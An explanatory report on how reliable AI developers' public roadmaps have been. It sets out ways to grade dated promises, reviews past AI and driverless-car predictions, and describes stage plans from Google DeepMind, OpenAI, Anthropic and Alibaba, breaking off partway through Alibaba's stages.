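# AI developers' public roadmaps for reasoning models and agents, and how reliable they have been

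## What a roadmap promises and how to check it

A roadmap in artificial intelligence is a developer's public statement of which capabilities or products it expects to reach, and in what order, with or without dates. Each stage is defined by what a system can do, such as reason through a problem or carry out a task. OpenAI has sorted AI systems into five such levels, and it later set a date for an "automated research intern", its name for a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. Comparing the promised date with the release date is not enough to check a roadmap, because the promised date may have been either a hope or a prediction, and the product may come out long before it works well.

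### Reasoning models and agents

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce new text. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in many intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and forced each clue to fit. A reasoning model checked a pencil, a candle and coffee beans against the clues and chose the coffee bean. The extra steps use more computing power for each question. They have helped most in fields such as mathematics, where a checker can verify each step, though a chain of thought can drift off topic or repeat itself.

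An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a code editor. For example, an agent can book a train ticket on the railway's website, whereas a chatbot would explain how to book one. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no accepted definition. It contrasts OpenAI's "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" with Anthropic's definition, which requires the model to "dynamically direct" its own processes and use of tools. Software that runs a language model through a fixed script could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used criteria that an outsider can check. Among other things, a system had to make at least three tool calls on its own from a general instruction, choose its own tools, and have write access to a computer, so that it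 could change things as well as read them.

### Stages, targets, forecasts and announcements

People often run together four kinds of statement about future AI systems. The examples here are invented.

- An ordered list of stages without dates: "First we will build systems that reason, then systems that act."
- A target, meaning a date the company says it is working toward: "We are working to release the assistant by June."
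- A forecast, meaning what the speaker expects to happen, ideally with a probability: "There is a 70 per cent chance that the assistant comes out by June."
- A product announcement: "The assistant goes on sale on 10 June."

An undated list commits its author only to an order. The example above would be wrong if agents arrived before reasoning models, but not if the stages arrived in the listed order after a ten-year wait.

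Targets and forecasts are easier to confuse, because both come with a date. OTexts' *1.2 Forecasting, planning and goals*, part of an online textbook, defines forecasting as predicting the future as accurately as possible from all the information available, and goals as what someone would like to have happen. It adds that managers too often set goals without forecasting whether they are realistic. Another textbook chapter, *21 Why does forecasting fail?*, explains that targets are useful because they motivate and coordinate people. A date can do that even if the executive who chose it privately thinks it will probably slip. A missed target therefore shows that the work took longer than the company aimed for, but not how long the company expected it to take.

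A single forecast with a probability is hard to test. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics during 2025. jessicata, who grades AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, marked the forecast false. But forecasts made at 60 per cent should be wrong four times in ten, so it takes many of them to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. Even a large set of forecasts is of limited use if they don't include probabilities. When Anthropic writes that it "expects" powerful AI by early 2027, a reader cannot tell whether that means 55 per cent or 95.

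A product announcement is the easiest of the four to check, because the product has a name and customers either can or cannot get it on the stated date.

### Three dates for one stage

A vague verb can refer to several events. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* uses the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" The driverless-taxi company could be said to "expand" when it issues a press release, gets a testing permit or carries a paying passenger, and those events come months apart. "Reaching" an AI stage is just as vague. It can refer to the day a product comes out, tests show the stated capability, or people rely on it in ordinary work.

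The release date is the simplest to establish, but it gives the least information about what the product can do. It also misses systems that a company uses only in-house. Staufer and colleagues left internal products and limited pre-releases out of their index, and Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know little about the systems developers run internally. A developer can therefore claim to have reached a stage based on a system that nobody else has seen.

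Developers sometimes have test results before they release a model. In 2025 an unreleased experimental OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. But the date on which a system "passes" depends heavily on the pass mark. Bengio and colleagues report that the best systems of their time had a 50 per cent success rate on software tasks lasting just over two hours, but reached 80 per cent only on tasks of about 25 minutes. Newer models have gone well beyond both figures. The pass mark still matters, because a developer that counts 50 per cent as success will announce a stage before its system is reliable enough for a customer who needs 80 per cent.

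Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do well in controlled tests but worse in real conditions. In one study they cite, an agent wrote code that worked, but people still had to put considerable effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. People usually come to rely on a tool gradually, and surveys can make that reliance seem closer than it is. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from mid-2025, in which 62 per cent of respondents said that their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. An organisation can experiment with agents for a long time without relying on them.

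The date a promise was kept depends on its wording. A promised product counts as delivered when the company releases it, and a promised capability counts when a test result first meets the description. A promised change in how people work can be confirmed only with evidence from workplaces.

### Lead time, slip and slip ratio

The simplest way to grade a dated promise is to mark it kept or broken, but this doesn't distinguish a promise kept late from one never kept. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades its own predictions this way. Each prediction has a named event, a threshold and a deadline about a year away. The misses have had more to do with timing than direction. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. The 2019 edition marked that a miss, but by 2022 chips were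 central to American export controls.

Measuring the delay keeps that information. Lead time is the time between a company's promise and the promised date. Slip is the actual date minus the promised date, so it is negative when the product comes early. The slip ratio is slip divided by lead time.

If a company promises in January to release an assistant in June but releases it in September, the lead time is 5 months and the slip is 3 months, so the slip ratio is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. Customers wait 1.6 times as long as the company told them to expect. If the company had made the promise three years ahead, the same 3-month slip would give a ratio of 3 ÷ 36, or about 0.08, which is much better planning. A product released on time scores 0.

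The ratio is misleading when the lead time is short. A product promised for next week that comes a week late has a ratio of 1, the same as a three-year plan that takes six years. Anyone comparing promises should also look at the slip in months. A product that goes on sale the day it is announced has no lead time and so no ratio.

### Conventions for untidy promises

The *Question Approval Checklist* from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, calls for absolute dates such as "September 26, 2021" in every question. Executives use phrases such as "the coming weeks", which have to be turned into dates in the same way for every company. This report uses the following rules throughout.

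- A named period falls due in its last month: "this summer" means August and "this year" means December.
- A range falls due at its far end, so "three to six months" means six.
- "A couple" means two and "a few" means three. "Weeks" with no number means four weeks, and "months" with no number means six months.
- "Soon" is not a date, and a promise of "soon" has no slip.
- Where both dates are known to the day, the slip is in days or weeks. Otherwise it is the difference between the months.

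The numbers for "a few" and "weeks" are arbitrary. Another reader could defend different ones, and any slip that rests on them is approximate.

A preview is a release limited in users, features or support, while general availability means that customers in general can use the finished product. If a company promises only a preview, releasing the preview fulfils the promise. For any other product promise, this report measures the delay up to general availability and also gives the preview date. Prediction markets can be more lenient. Under the rules of a market on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which Struct reproduces, an open beta or an open waiting list counts as a release, but a closed beta does not.

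If a company moves a date, the original promise still counts, and the new date counts as a second promise. Otherwise a company could erase any delay by announcing it in advance. The table applies different readings to the invented assistant, which in this version also had a July preview for invited testers.

| What the company said | What counts as arrival | Lead time | Slip | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
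| In January: "in June" | General availability, September | 5 months | 3 months | 0.6 |
| In January: "in June" | Preview, July | 5 months | 1 month | 0.2 |
| In January: "in a few months", read as three | General availability, September | 3 months | 5 months | 1.7 |
| In January: "in a few months", read as five | General availability, September | 5 months | 3 months | 0.6 |
| In January: "this summer" | General availability, September | 7 months | 1 month | 0.1 |
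| In May: "in September, not June" | General availability, September | 4 months | 0 | 0 |

Every row that ends in September describes the same release of the same product, yet the ratio ranges from 0 to 1.7. Someone who wants to make the company look good or bad can do much of that by choosing the convention.

A cancelled product has no actual delivery date from which to calculate a slip, so cancellations need a separate count. Leaving them out makes a company's record look better than it is. If a company makes ten promises, delivers eight of them a month late on average and drops the other two, the one-month average covers only the eight and omits the two worst failures. If a product is overdue but not cancelled, its slip is still growing, so the current figure is a minimum.

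### Resolution criteria and judges

Slip is the actual date minus the promised date, and establishing the actual date requires a resolution criterion, the observable fact that settles whether a forecast came true. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* include a test named after the forecasting researcher Phil Tetlock. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitively whether the event happened. "Our agents will be useful colleagues by June" fails because the clairvoyant could watch every office in the world through June and still not know whether it had come true. Without an actual date, the slip can't be calculated.

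Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the standard example of the problem. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists "AGI" among terms with too many meanings, and two forecasters in jessicata's collection of predictions used it for different events. Victor Taelin, who bet on AGI by the end of 2025, defined it as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant (software that checks proofs) as competently as he does. David Patterson, who gave "zero chance" that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2026, meant AI that can do all jobs.

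A prediction that includes a number can still be hard to check. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". jessicata took September as the deadline and judged the prediction false "in the relevant sense". A commenter objected that Amodei might have meant lines of code. jessicata replied that a short script can generate any number of lines, and that code merged at particular large technology companies would be a better measure. After checking the transcript, the commenter guessed that Amodei meant "economically useful code". Each reading needs different data, and the prediction could be true on one and false on another.

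When a prediction is ambiguously worded, whether it counts as correct depends on who judges it. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat for less than $100. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as "regularly" selling a dish, and an arbiter had to decide. Metaculus leaves such decisions to its own administrators and does not let authors resolve their own questions.

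The State of AI Report grades its own predictions, and for that reason warns readers to be suspicious of the verdict "partial". Of its ten predictions from 2025, two were hits, five were partials and three were misses. It scores 20 per cent if only full hits count, and 45 per cent if each partial counts as half. But the report publishes a justification with each verdict and keeps the original wording of its predictions, so readers who disagree can regrade them.

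Choosing which promises to grade also requires judgement. jessicata calls the yearly list a convenience sample and points out that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI.

AI developers have more control over the assessment than either of these graders, because a developer can define the stage, build the system, run the tests and announce the result, sometimes using internal data that it does not publish. Its announcement that it has reached a stage is good evidence of when it made the claim, but outside tests and users are needed to establish whether the system does what the stage requires. Where there are none, the stage counts as claimed rather than reached.

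## Dated plans for thinking machines before 2023

Researchers, governments and companies have been setting dates for thinking machines since the 1950s, and most of those dates have now passed. Some milestones were reached decades late, by methods the forecasters didn't have in mind. Others were demonstrated roughly on time, but hardly anyone went on to use the machines.

### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

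On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a speech at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared it with Allen Newell, a fellow AI pioneer, and it was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). In it, they made four predictions for the next ten years. The most famous was that a digital computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition", as quoted by AGIRecord, a website that collects old AI predictions. The other three were that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, that one would write music of real aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

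The speech also contained a much larger, undated claim that machines would "in a visible future" handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020).

Simon and Newell had some basis for the chess prediction, since they had helped write a chess program at the RAND Corporation. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a contemporary who had read about that program and recalled laughing at the prediction "because I knew too much about chess". The contemporary misdates the speech, so the recollection is weak evidence of what people thought at the time. But the scepticism was justified, since the best chess programs still played well below master level in 1968, according to AGIRecord.

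IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. The prediction's deadline was November 1967, so the win came about 29.5 years late on a lead time of 10 years, a slip ratio of about 3. This reading is generous because the match was an exhibition and did not make Deep Blue the official champion.

Simon and Newell expected progress to come from heuristics, rules of thumb for solving a problem without examining every possibility. Deep Blue used some chess heuristics, but much of its strength came from special chips that let it examine about 200 million positions a second. Research into human-like problem solving would therefore have been a poor guide to when a computer would win at chess.

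The theorem prediction is harder to grade. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years. People had already stated the conjecture, so the program proved a new theorem but did not discover it.

### Japan's inference machines

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 as a ten-year programme with its own budget and staff. In three phases, researchers would develop the basic components, combine them into subsystems and build a complete prototype of an "inference machine", a computer designed to draw conclusions from stored facts and rules. Ordinary computers could do this too, but the project's leaders expected many processors working in parallel to do it far faster. They aimed for 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second. Early planning documents also described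 machines that would translate between languages and understand speech.

In 1992 the project's institute in Tokyo demonstrated working parallel inference machines, roughly on schedule. The project had not delivered the broader abilities by then, and no manufacturer turned the prototypes into a successful product line. Ordinary workstations had become so fast and cheap that customers had little reason to buy a specialised machine. The ministry offered the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners.

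The project did well on its promise to build a parallel inference machine by 1992, but badly on its promise of a new generation of computers that people in Japan would use.

### DARPA's vehicle, pilot's assistant and battle planner

The United States started its own programme in 1983 under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) estimated the cost at about $600 million over the first five years and described three military applications: an autonomous land vehicle, a "Pilot's Associate" and a battle management system for the navy.

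DARPA included the applications partly to sell the programme. Robert Kahn, who headed the agency's computing office, wanted to fund general research and thought it somewhat futile to specify applications in advance. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, believed that politicians would not pay for a "technology base" without knowing what it would do and by when. Cooper's view prevailed, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*.

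The vehicle was the most ambitious of the three. DARPA imagined it crossing up to 50 km of open country on a reconnaissance mission, at up to 60 km/h. Its navigation software would be an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human expertise. DARPA estimated that it would need about 6,500 rules and have to apply rules 7,000 times a second, while existing systems managed 50 to 100. Vision was further behind. A university robot that drove itself down corridors needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre it moved.

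The plan gave vision research a series of dated objectives:

- by fiscal year 1986, recognise simple terrain with crude objects;
- by 1988, match landmarks with a map in simple terrain;
- by 1990, recognise landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain;
- by 1992, carry out reconnaissance in a changing environment.

To set the vehicle's milestones, Clinton Kelly, who helped define the applications, and Ronald Ohlander, who oversaw vision research, asked experienced vision researchers what would be reasonable. Kelly thought their answers far too conservative and, in his words, "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and the two sides compromised on targets deliberately set beyond the researchers' forecasts. Good Science Project reports that Ohlander still considered the vehicle "a real stretch".

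According to Roland's history of the programme, *Strategic Computing* (2002), the vehicle fell behind schedule in 1986 but passed its obstacle-avoidance tests in 1987 after an overhaul. Parts of its vision and reasoning software were used in two remotely operated vehicles, but the army had never seen an urgent need for a robot scout and did not get one from the programme.

The driving part of the goal came in October 2005, 13 years after the final vision objective fell due. Five driverless vehicles completed a desert course of about 210 km in a DARPA competition. The winner, Stanford University's Stanley, relied on laser sensors, satellite positioning and machine learning, whereas the 1983 plan had relied on thousands of handwritten rules. Stanley did not have to carry out reconnaissance.

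In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated a version of the Pilot's Associate in a cockpit simulation. It dealt with a stuck fuel valve, revised the mission plan and advised the pilot on evasive action, but took 180 minutes to process a 30-minute flight. The planners expected faster computers to close that gap, and Good Science Project finds that computing improved about as fast as they had assumed. Pleased with the demonstration, the Air Force hoped to have a system in aircraft within three years. It moved the project into further development after a second successful demonstration in November 1989.

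By about 1991 it was clear that the system would not reach working cockpits. It combined several expert systems, which sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. Lockheed found a way to make the advice more coherent, but the software still could not recognise certain manoeuvres or predict the resulting positions. Sheila Banks and Carl Lizza, who worked on the project for the Air Force, wrote in 1991 that it "often needed nonexistent technology to implement the design". DARPA had originally proposed comparing pilots' combat performance with and without the system on an instrumented flight range, which would have been a much better test than a simulator.

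The navy did use its battle management software. In 1985 the developers installed computers at Pearl Harbor, in a room near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters, and later fed them the same data that headquarters received. Naval officers tried each version and told the developers what to change. By 1987 the system could do tasks in 90 minutes that usually took the staff 15 hours, and the navy was routinely using it to monitor its ships' readiness.

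Good Science Project treats this as a clear success, but Roland's account makes it a smaller one. The software in routine use was one of five planned expert systems. Work on another began in August 1987, nearly a year late, and work on the remaining three did not start until 1988. A related system for individual ships went on a six-month tour aboard the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson, although it could not yet work in real time.

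Speech recognition stayed closest to its timetable. DARPA wanted a system that recognised sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary by fiscal year 1988. By 1987 Carnegie Mellon University had one that recognised 1,000 words in real time with more than 90 per cent accuracy. The objective for 1992 was to recognise 10,000 words from any speaker. Good Science Project notes that the managers never had to lower this objective, but that does not show that they met it.

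Budget cuts reasonably explain some of the delay, because the plan's dates depended on its budget. The plan assumed $95 million for 1985 and $150 million for 1986. Roland puts actual spending in 1985 at $68.2 million and the money effectively available in 1986 at $104 million. Some insiders blamed the cuts for the programme's failure to achieve more, and the vehicle and battle management teams did not get the parallel computers they expected. The cuts are a weaker explanation for the Pilot's Associate, because Banks and Lizza described gaps in basic research that a larger project budget might not have closed by 1991.

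### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are systems that act, and their failures are easy to see. They also show how far a demonstration can be from a service. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon minivan steered itself for about 98 per cent of a trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while researchers worked the accelerator and brakes. Companies later began to name years when the public would ride in driverless cars. The table counts a service as having arrived once members of the public could use it without a safety driver, and gives slip and lead time in months.

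| Company and promise | Due | What was running by then | What followed | Slip ÷ lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, September 2012: ordinary people would experience self-driving cars within a number of years "you can count on one hand" | September 2017 | A trial for selected Phoenix residents, with safety drivers | Public driverless service in Phoenix, October 2020, under the name Waymo | 37 ÷ 60 = 0.6 |
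| Ford, August 2016: a mass-produced ride-hailing car with no steering wheel or pedals in 2021 | December 2021 | Tests with safety drivers | Argo AI, Ford's self-driving partner, closed in 2022 | Cancelled |
| General Motors, November 2017: a commercial robotaxi service in 2019 | December 2019 | Tests with safety drivers | Paid driverless rides in San Francisco, June 2022, from its subsidiary Cruise | 30 ÷ 25 = 1.2 |
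| Tesla, April 2019: more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | December 2020 | Driver assistance that needed an attentive driver | A small service in Austin from June 2025, at first with a company monitor in each car | At least 70 ÷ 20 = 3.5 |

Google's score depends on what counts as "experiencing" a self-driving car. The Phoenix trial opened to selected residents in April 2017, so on a loose reading the company was five months early. The figure for Tesla is a minimum because it still had far fewer than a million robotaxis in 2026. Elon Musk, its chief executive, also said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but the company missed that deadline.

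General Motors delivered a robotaxi service, but it didn't last. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024. The slip ratio of 1.2 accounts for the service's launch date but not its closure.

In 2026 Waymo carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, including Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Tesla began offering some rides in Austin without a safety monitor in January. Driverless cars have moved from demonstration to ordinary use, but only within defined service areas. Ford and General Motors dropped out before the market became large.

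### OpenAI's undated goals of 2016

Six months after its founding, OpenAI (2016) published four technical goals. None had a deadline, but OpenAI could still meet, drop or replace them.

One of OpenAI's goals was to measure progress with a "living metric", a set of games, robotics problems and language tasks that a single agent could attempt. OpenAI released a platform for this called Universe in December 2016, and MIT Technology Review reported that it included more than a thousand games. OpenAI later deprecated Universe in favour of another collection of games, and it now reports its models' abilities on many separate tests instead of a single metric.

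OpenAI's 2016 plan also included getting an off-the-shelf robot to do basic housework. In 2019 its researchers trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube, but the hand succeeded only about 20 per cent of the time on the hardest scrambles. The company then disbanded its robotics team, which became public in 2021. It has since returned to robotics but has not produced the planned household robot.

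OpenAI's language goal was an agent that could carry out a complex task described in words and ask for clarification when the task was ambiguous. OpenAI noted at the time that no promising algorithms existed for holding a conversation or fully understanding a document. This goal has largely been met. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could converse and ask clarifying questions, and later systems added tools for carrying out tasks. The key advance was the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published a year after OpenAI set the goal.

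OpenAI's remaining goal was to build one agent that could solve any game in the initial metric. It instead put much of its effort into Dota 2, and its system beat the world champions in 2019. Dota 2 was harder than most of the games in Universe, but the system could play nothing else. OpenAI dropped its project to build a general game-player.

Of the four goals, the language goal turned out to matter most to OpenAI's business, but nothing in the 2016 list indicated that it would overtake the robot and the games. An undated list can usefully show a developer's interests and still be a poor guide to what will arrive first.

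### What past predictions have in common

A handful of famous cases may be unrepresentative, because people remember the most embarrassing predictions. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

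To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year by which a forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance, or the median answer in a survey. If someone had given a date only for partial or superhuman AI, he used that date unchanged. He therefore treated different events as the same and gave a whole survey the same weight as one person's guess.

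The predictions that Armstrong and Sotala examined often disagreed by fifty years. Predictors most often expected AI 16 to 25 years ahead, in 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert". The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when AI would arrive. They also found little support for the popular theory that people predict AI just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.

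Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion about experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had apparently misread a column in their spreadsheet, and they agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert made it. Some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups.

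Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* reports that 54 per cent of predictions by researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 per cent for futurists, 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for everyone else. The groups seem to differ, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The figures can't show which group is more accurate, because most of the predicted dates had not yet passed.

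Old and new predictions resemble each other, which AI Impacts regards as weak evidence that new information has little effect on the dates people choose. But the fifteen failures are a skewed sample, because a prediction could only have failed by 2012 if it was old or had a short deadline.

Armstrong and Sotala also drew a distinction, independent of the spreadsheet, between progress by "grind", meaning a large but familiar amount of work, and progress that needs a new insight. Video-game studios often announce release dates that are too early, but rarely absurdly so, because they have made games before. Mathematicians seldom predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. DARPA put the navy's planning software and the autonomous vehicle on the same kind of timeline. The software was mostly grind, since expert systems already worked in business, but the vehicle needed advances in machine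 vision that nobody knew how to make.

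## Stage plans published from 2023 to 2025

Between November 2023 and September 2025, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba each divided the progress of AI into stages. Only Anthropic and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attached years to theirs. The plans also use some of the same words for different things. OpenAI uses "agent" for the third of its five levels, while Google DeepMind uses it for the most independent kind of system on its scale.

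### Google DeepMind's scales for performance and autonomy

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, wanted to do for AI what the car industry's levels of automation had done for self-driving cars, which was to give people a common way to describe progress. They worked at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. They rate a system's performance by comparing it with people:

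- Level 1, "emerging": equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- Level 2, "competent": at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- Level 3, "expert": in the top 10 per cent of skilled adults.
- Level 4, "exceptional" (originally "virtuoso"): in the top 1 per cent.
- Level 5, "superhuman": better than everyone.

"Skilled" means having the skill in question, so a system's English essays compete only with those of people who can write English.

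Morris and colleagues also separate narrow systems from general ones. A narrow system needs to reach a level only on its own task, while a general one must reach it on most mental tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, therefore counts as superhuman but narrow. They rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as general but only "emerging". It could write short essays at a competent level, but it was worse at mathematics and at getting facts right.

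Autonomy has a separate scale, which runs from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. Better performance makes the higher levels practical, but designers and users choose which level to use. A driving instructor, for example, may want a learner to do all the driving in a car that could drive itself. Morris and colleagues define an agent as fully autonomous AI, and expected that this level would probably require an exceptional or superhuman general system.

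The scale measures capability and has no dates. Morris and colleagues warned that progress between levels might be uneven. They did not propose a test, and they left open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass, saying only that the share would probably be very high but below 100 per cent. They rate what a system can do, whether or not it has been released, and they recognised that ordinary users may get less out of it. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as expert, but thought it might be only competent in practice because most people found it hard to write good instructions for it.

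Later researchers have tried to fill these gaps. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel replaced the choice between narrow and general with five grades of generality. A follow-up from Google DeepMind, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), proposed a list of mental abilities to test and found that existing tests still missed parts of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that choosing the tests, certifying the results and revising the levels all remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the levels.

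### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI showed its levels to staff at a meeting on 9 July 2024, and a spokesperson described them to Bloomberg, which published the story two days later. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving*, executives and other senior leaders had drawn them up and might still change them after hearing from employees, investors and the board. The levels were:

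1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which can do basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools to hand.
3. Agents, which can spend several days taking actions on a user's behalf.
4. Innovators, which can come up with new innovations.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an organisation.

OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company was at level 1 and close to level 2. They also demonstrated a research project that they thought showed some human-like reasoning. The project used GPT-4, the company's main model at the time.

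Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists shorter definitions from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced. Level 2 is "human-level problem-solving", level 3 is "systems that can take actions" and level 4 is "AI that can aid in invention". These are much easier to meet. For example, a program that books one train ticket can take actions without working for several days. The date when OpenAI reached level 3 therefore depends on the definition used, and the answers could be years apart.

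Even the longer definition of level 3 is ambiguous, because "several days" could refer to how long the agent runs or to how long a person would need for the same work. An agent might finish two days of human work in an hour. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the human time. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that METR found Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks that would take a person at least 16 hours. That is two working days, but METR's measure requires the model to succeed only half the time.

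Level 2, "human-level problem solving," is no easier to define. Axios suspected that it might be as hard to specify as AGI itself, in which case OpenAI had replaced one vague term with another.

AGI is not one of the five levels, although OpenAI's stated mission is to make sure that AGI benefits everyone. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked whether AGI would arrive at level 4, level 5 or some later level. The answer mattered financially because Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, and under OpenAI's rules at the time, its board decided when the company had reached it. Goldman suggested that OpenAI might prefer to keep its options open, and might skip a level or two and announce AGI directly. This is speculation about motives, but reaching a level would have had no effect under the Microsoft agreement.

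The levels had no dates. Altman came closest to giving one in September 2024, just after OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1. Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* reports that he placed o1 at the beginning of level 2. He said the move from level 1 had taken a while, but that level 2 "enables level three relatively quickly".

### The plans with years

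On 24 February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first reasoning model. The announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, ends with a chart in which Claude goes from assistant to pioneer. Marketing AI Institute's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3.7 Sonnet* gives the years and some of the wording. In 2024 Claude assists people with their current work. In 2025 it collaborates, doing "hours of independent work for you". The next stage begins in 2027, when Claude pioneers, finding "breakthrough solutions to challenging problems that would have taken teams years to achieve".

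The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Claude 3.7 Sonnet hybrid AI model and Claude Code* treated the chart as a prediction. Anthropic did not say whether the years were forecasts or targets, and it gave no probabilities.

The first stage was already over, and the second was close. Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that Claude Code, its new programming agent, had finished tasks in one pass that would normally take a person 45 minutes or more. It later estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do tasks of about an hour and a half. That length had to double once or twice to reach "hours" by the end of 2025.

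The 2027 stage is a far bigger step. By June 2026 Anthropic estimated that AI systems could manage week-long tasks in 2027 if the trend in task length held. A week of one person's work is far less than years of a team's. A system might still make a breakthrough on a problem that happens to suit it, as AlphaFold did with proteins, but the trend in task length gives little reason to expect one by a particular year. Anthropic was more cautious in another list of stages, published in *When AI builds itself*, which describes how AI has changed the company's own work. The final stage in that list, when agents could build and train new models, is dated "20XX?".

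Altman gave his own sequence twice in 2025, first at an event held by the investment firm Sequoia Capital (transcribed in Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the 'Core AI Subscription'*, 2025). He expected 2025 to be a year of agents doing work, especially programming. He expected AI to discover new things in 2026, and "maybe" to make, or help people make, very large scientific discoveries. For 2027, he guessed that robots would go "from a curiosity to a serious economic creator of value". He called all this an "off the top of my head kind of guess".

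The second version was more careful. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay of 10 June 2025, Altman wrote that agents able to do "real cognitive work" had already arrived. Systems that could "figure out novel insights" would "likely" arrive in 2026, and robots that could do tasks in the real world "may" arrive in 2027. He now predicted insights of unstated size instead of very large discoveries, and he no longer said the robots would be economically important.

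Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, makes a similar point in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He calls Altman's sequence a bold prediction, apart from the word "may" and the open question of what the terms mean. "Likely" suggests a probability above one half, but Altman commits to almost nothing by writing "may". Robots have also been doing tasks in factories for decades.

The sequence partly matches OpenAI's levels. Agents and novel insights correspond roughly to levels 3 and 4, but the sequence also includes robots, which are not on the scale, and omits organisations. It does not seem to be OpenAI's internal schedule. At the Sequoia event, Altman said that the company had "no master plan" beyond making great models and good products, and that it took one or two steps at a time. He added that he had never seen people who work backwards from a grand goal "really massively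 succeed".

### Alibaba's three stages

Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, develops the Qwen family of models and sells cloud computing. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a plan in Hangzhou on 24 September 2025. Afra, a guest columnist for the newsletter ChinaTalk, published a full English version of the speech. Wu's goal was artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people and can improve itself, and he described three stages on the way:

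- "Emergence of intelligence", in which AI learns from the written record of human knowledge. It can hold conversations, answer questions and begin to reason in several steps.
- "Autonomous action", in which AI assists people by breaking down complex goals, using tools and writing its own software.
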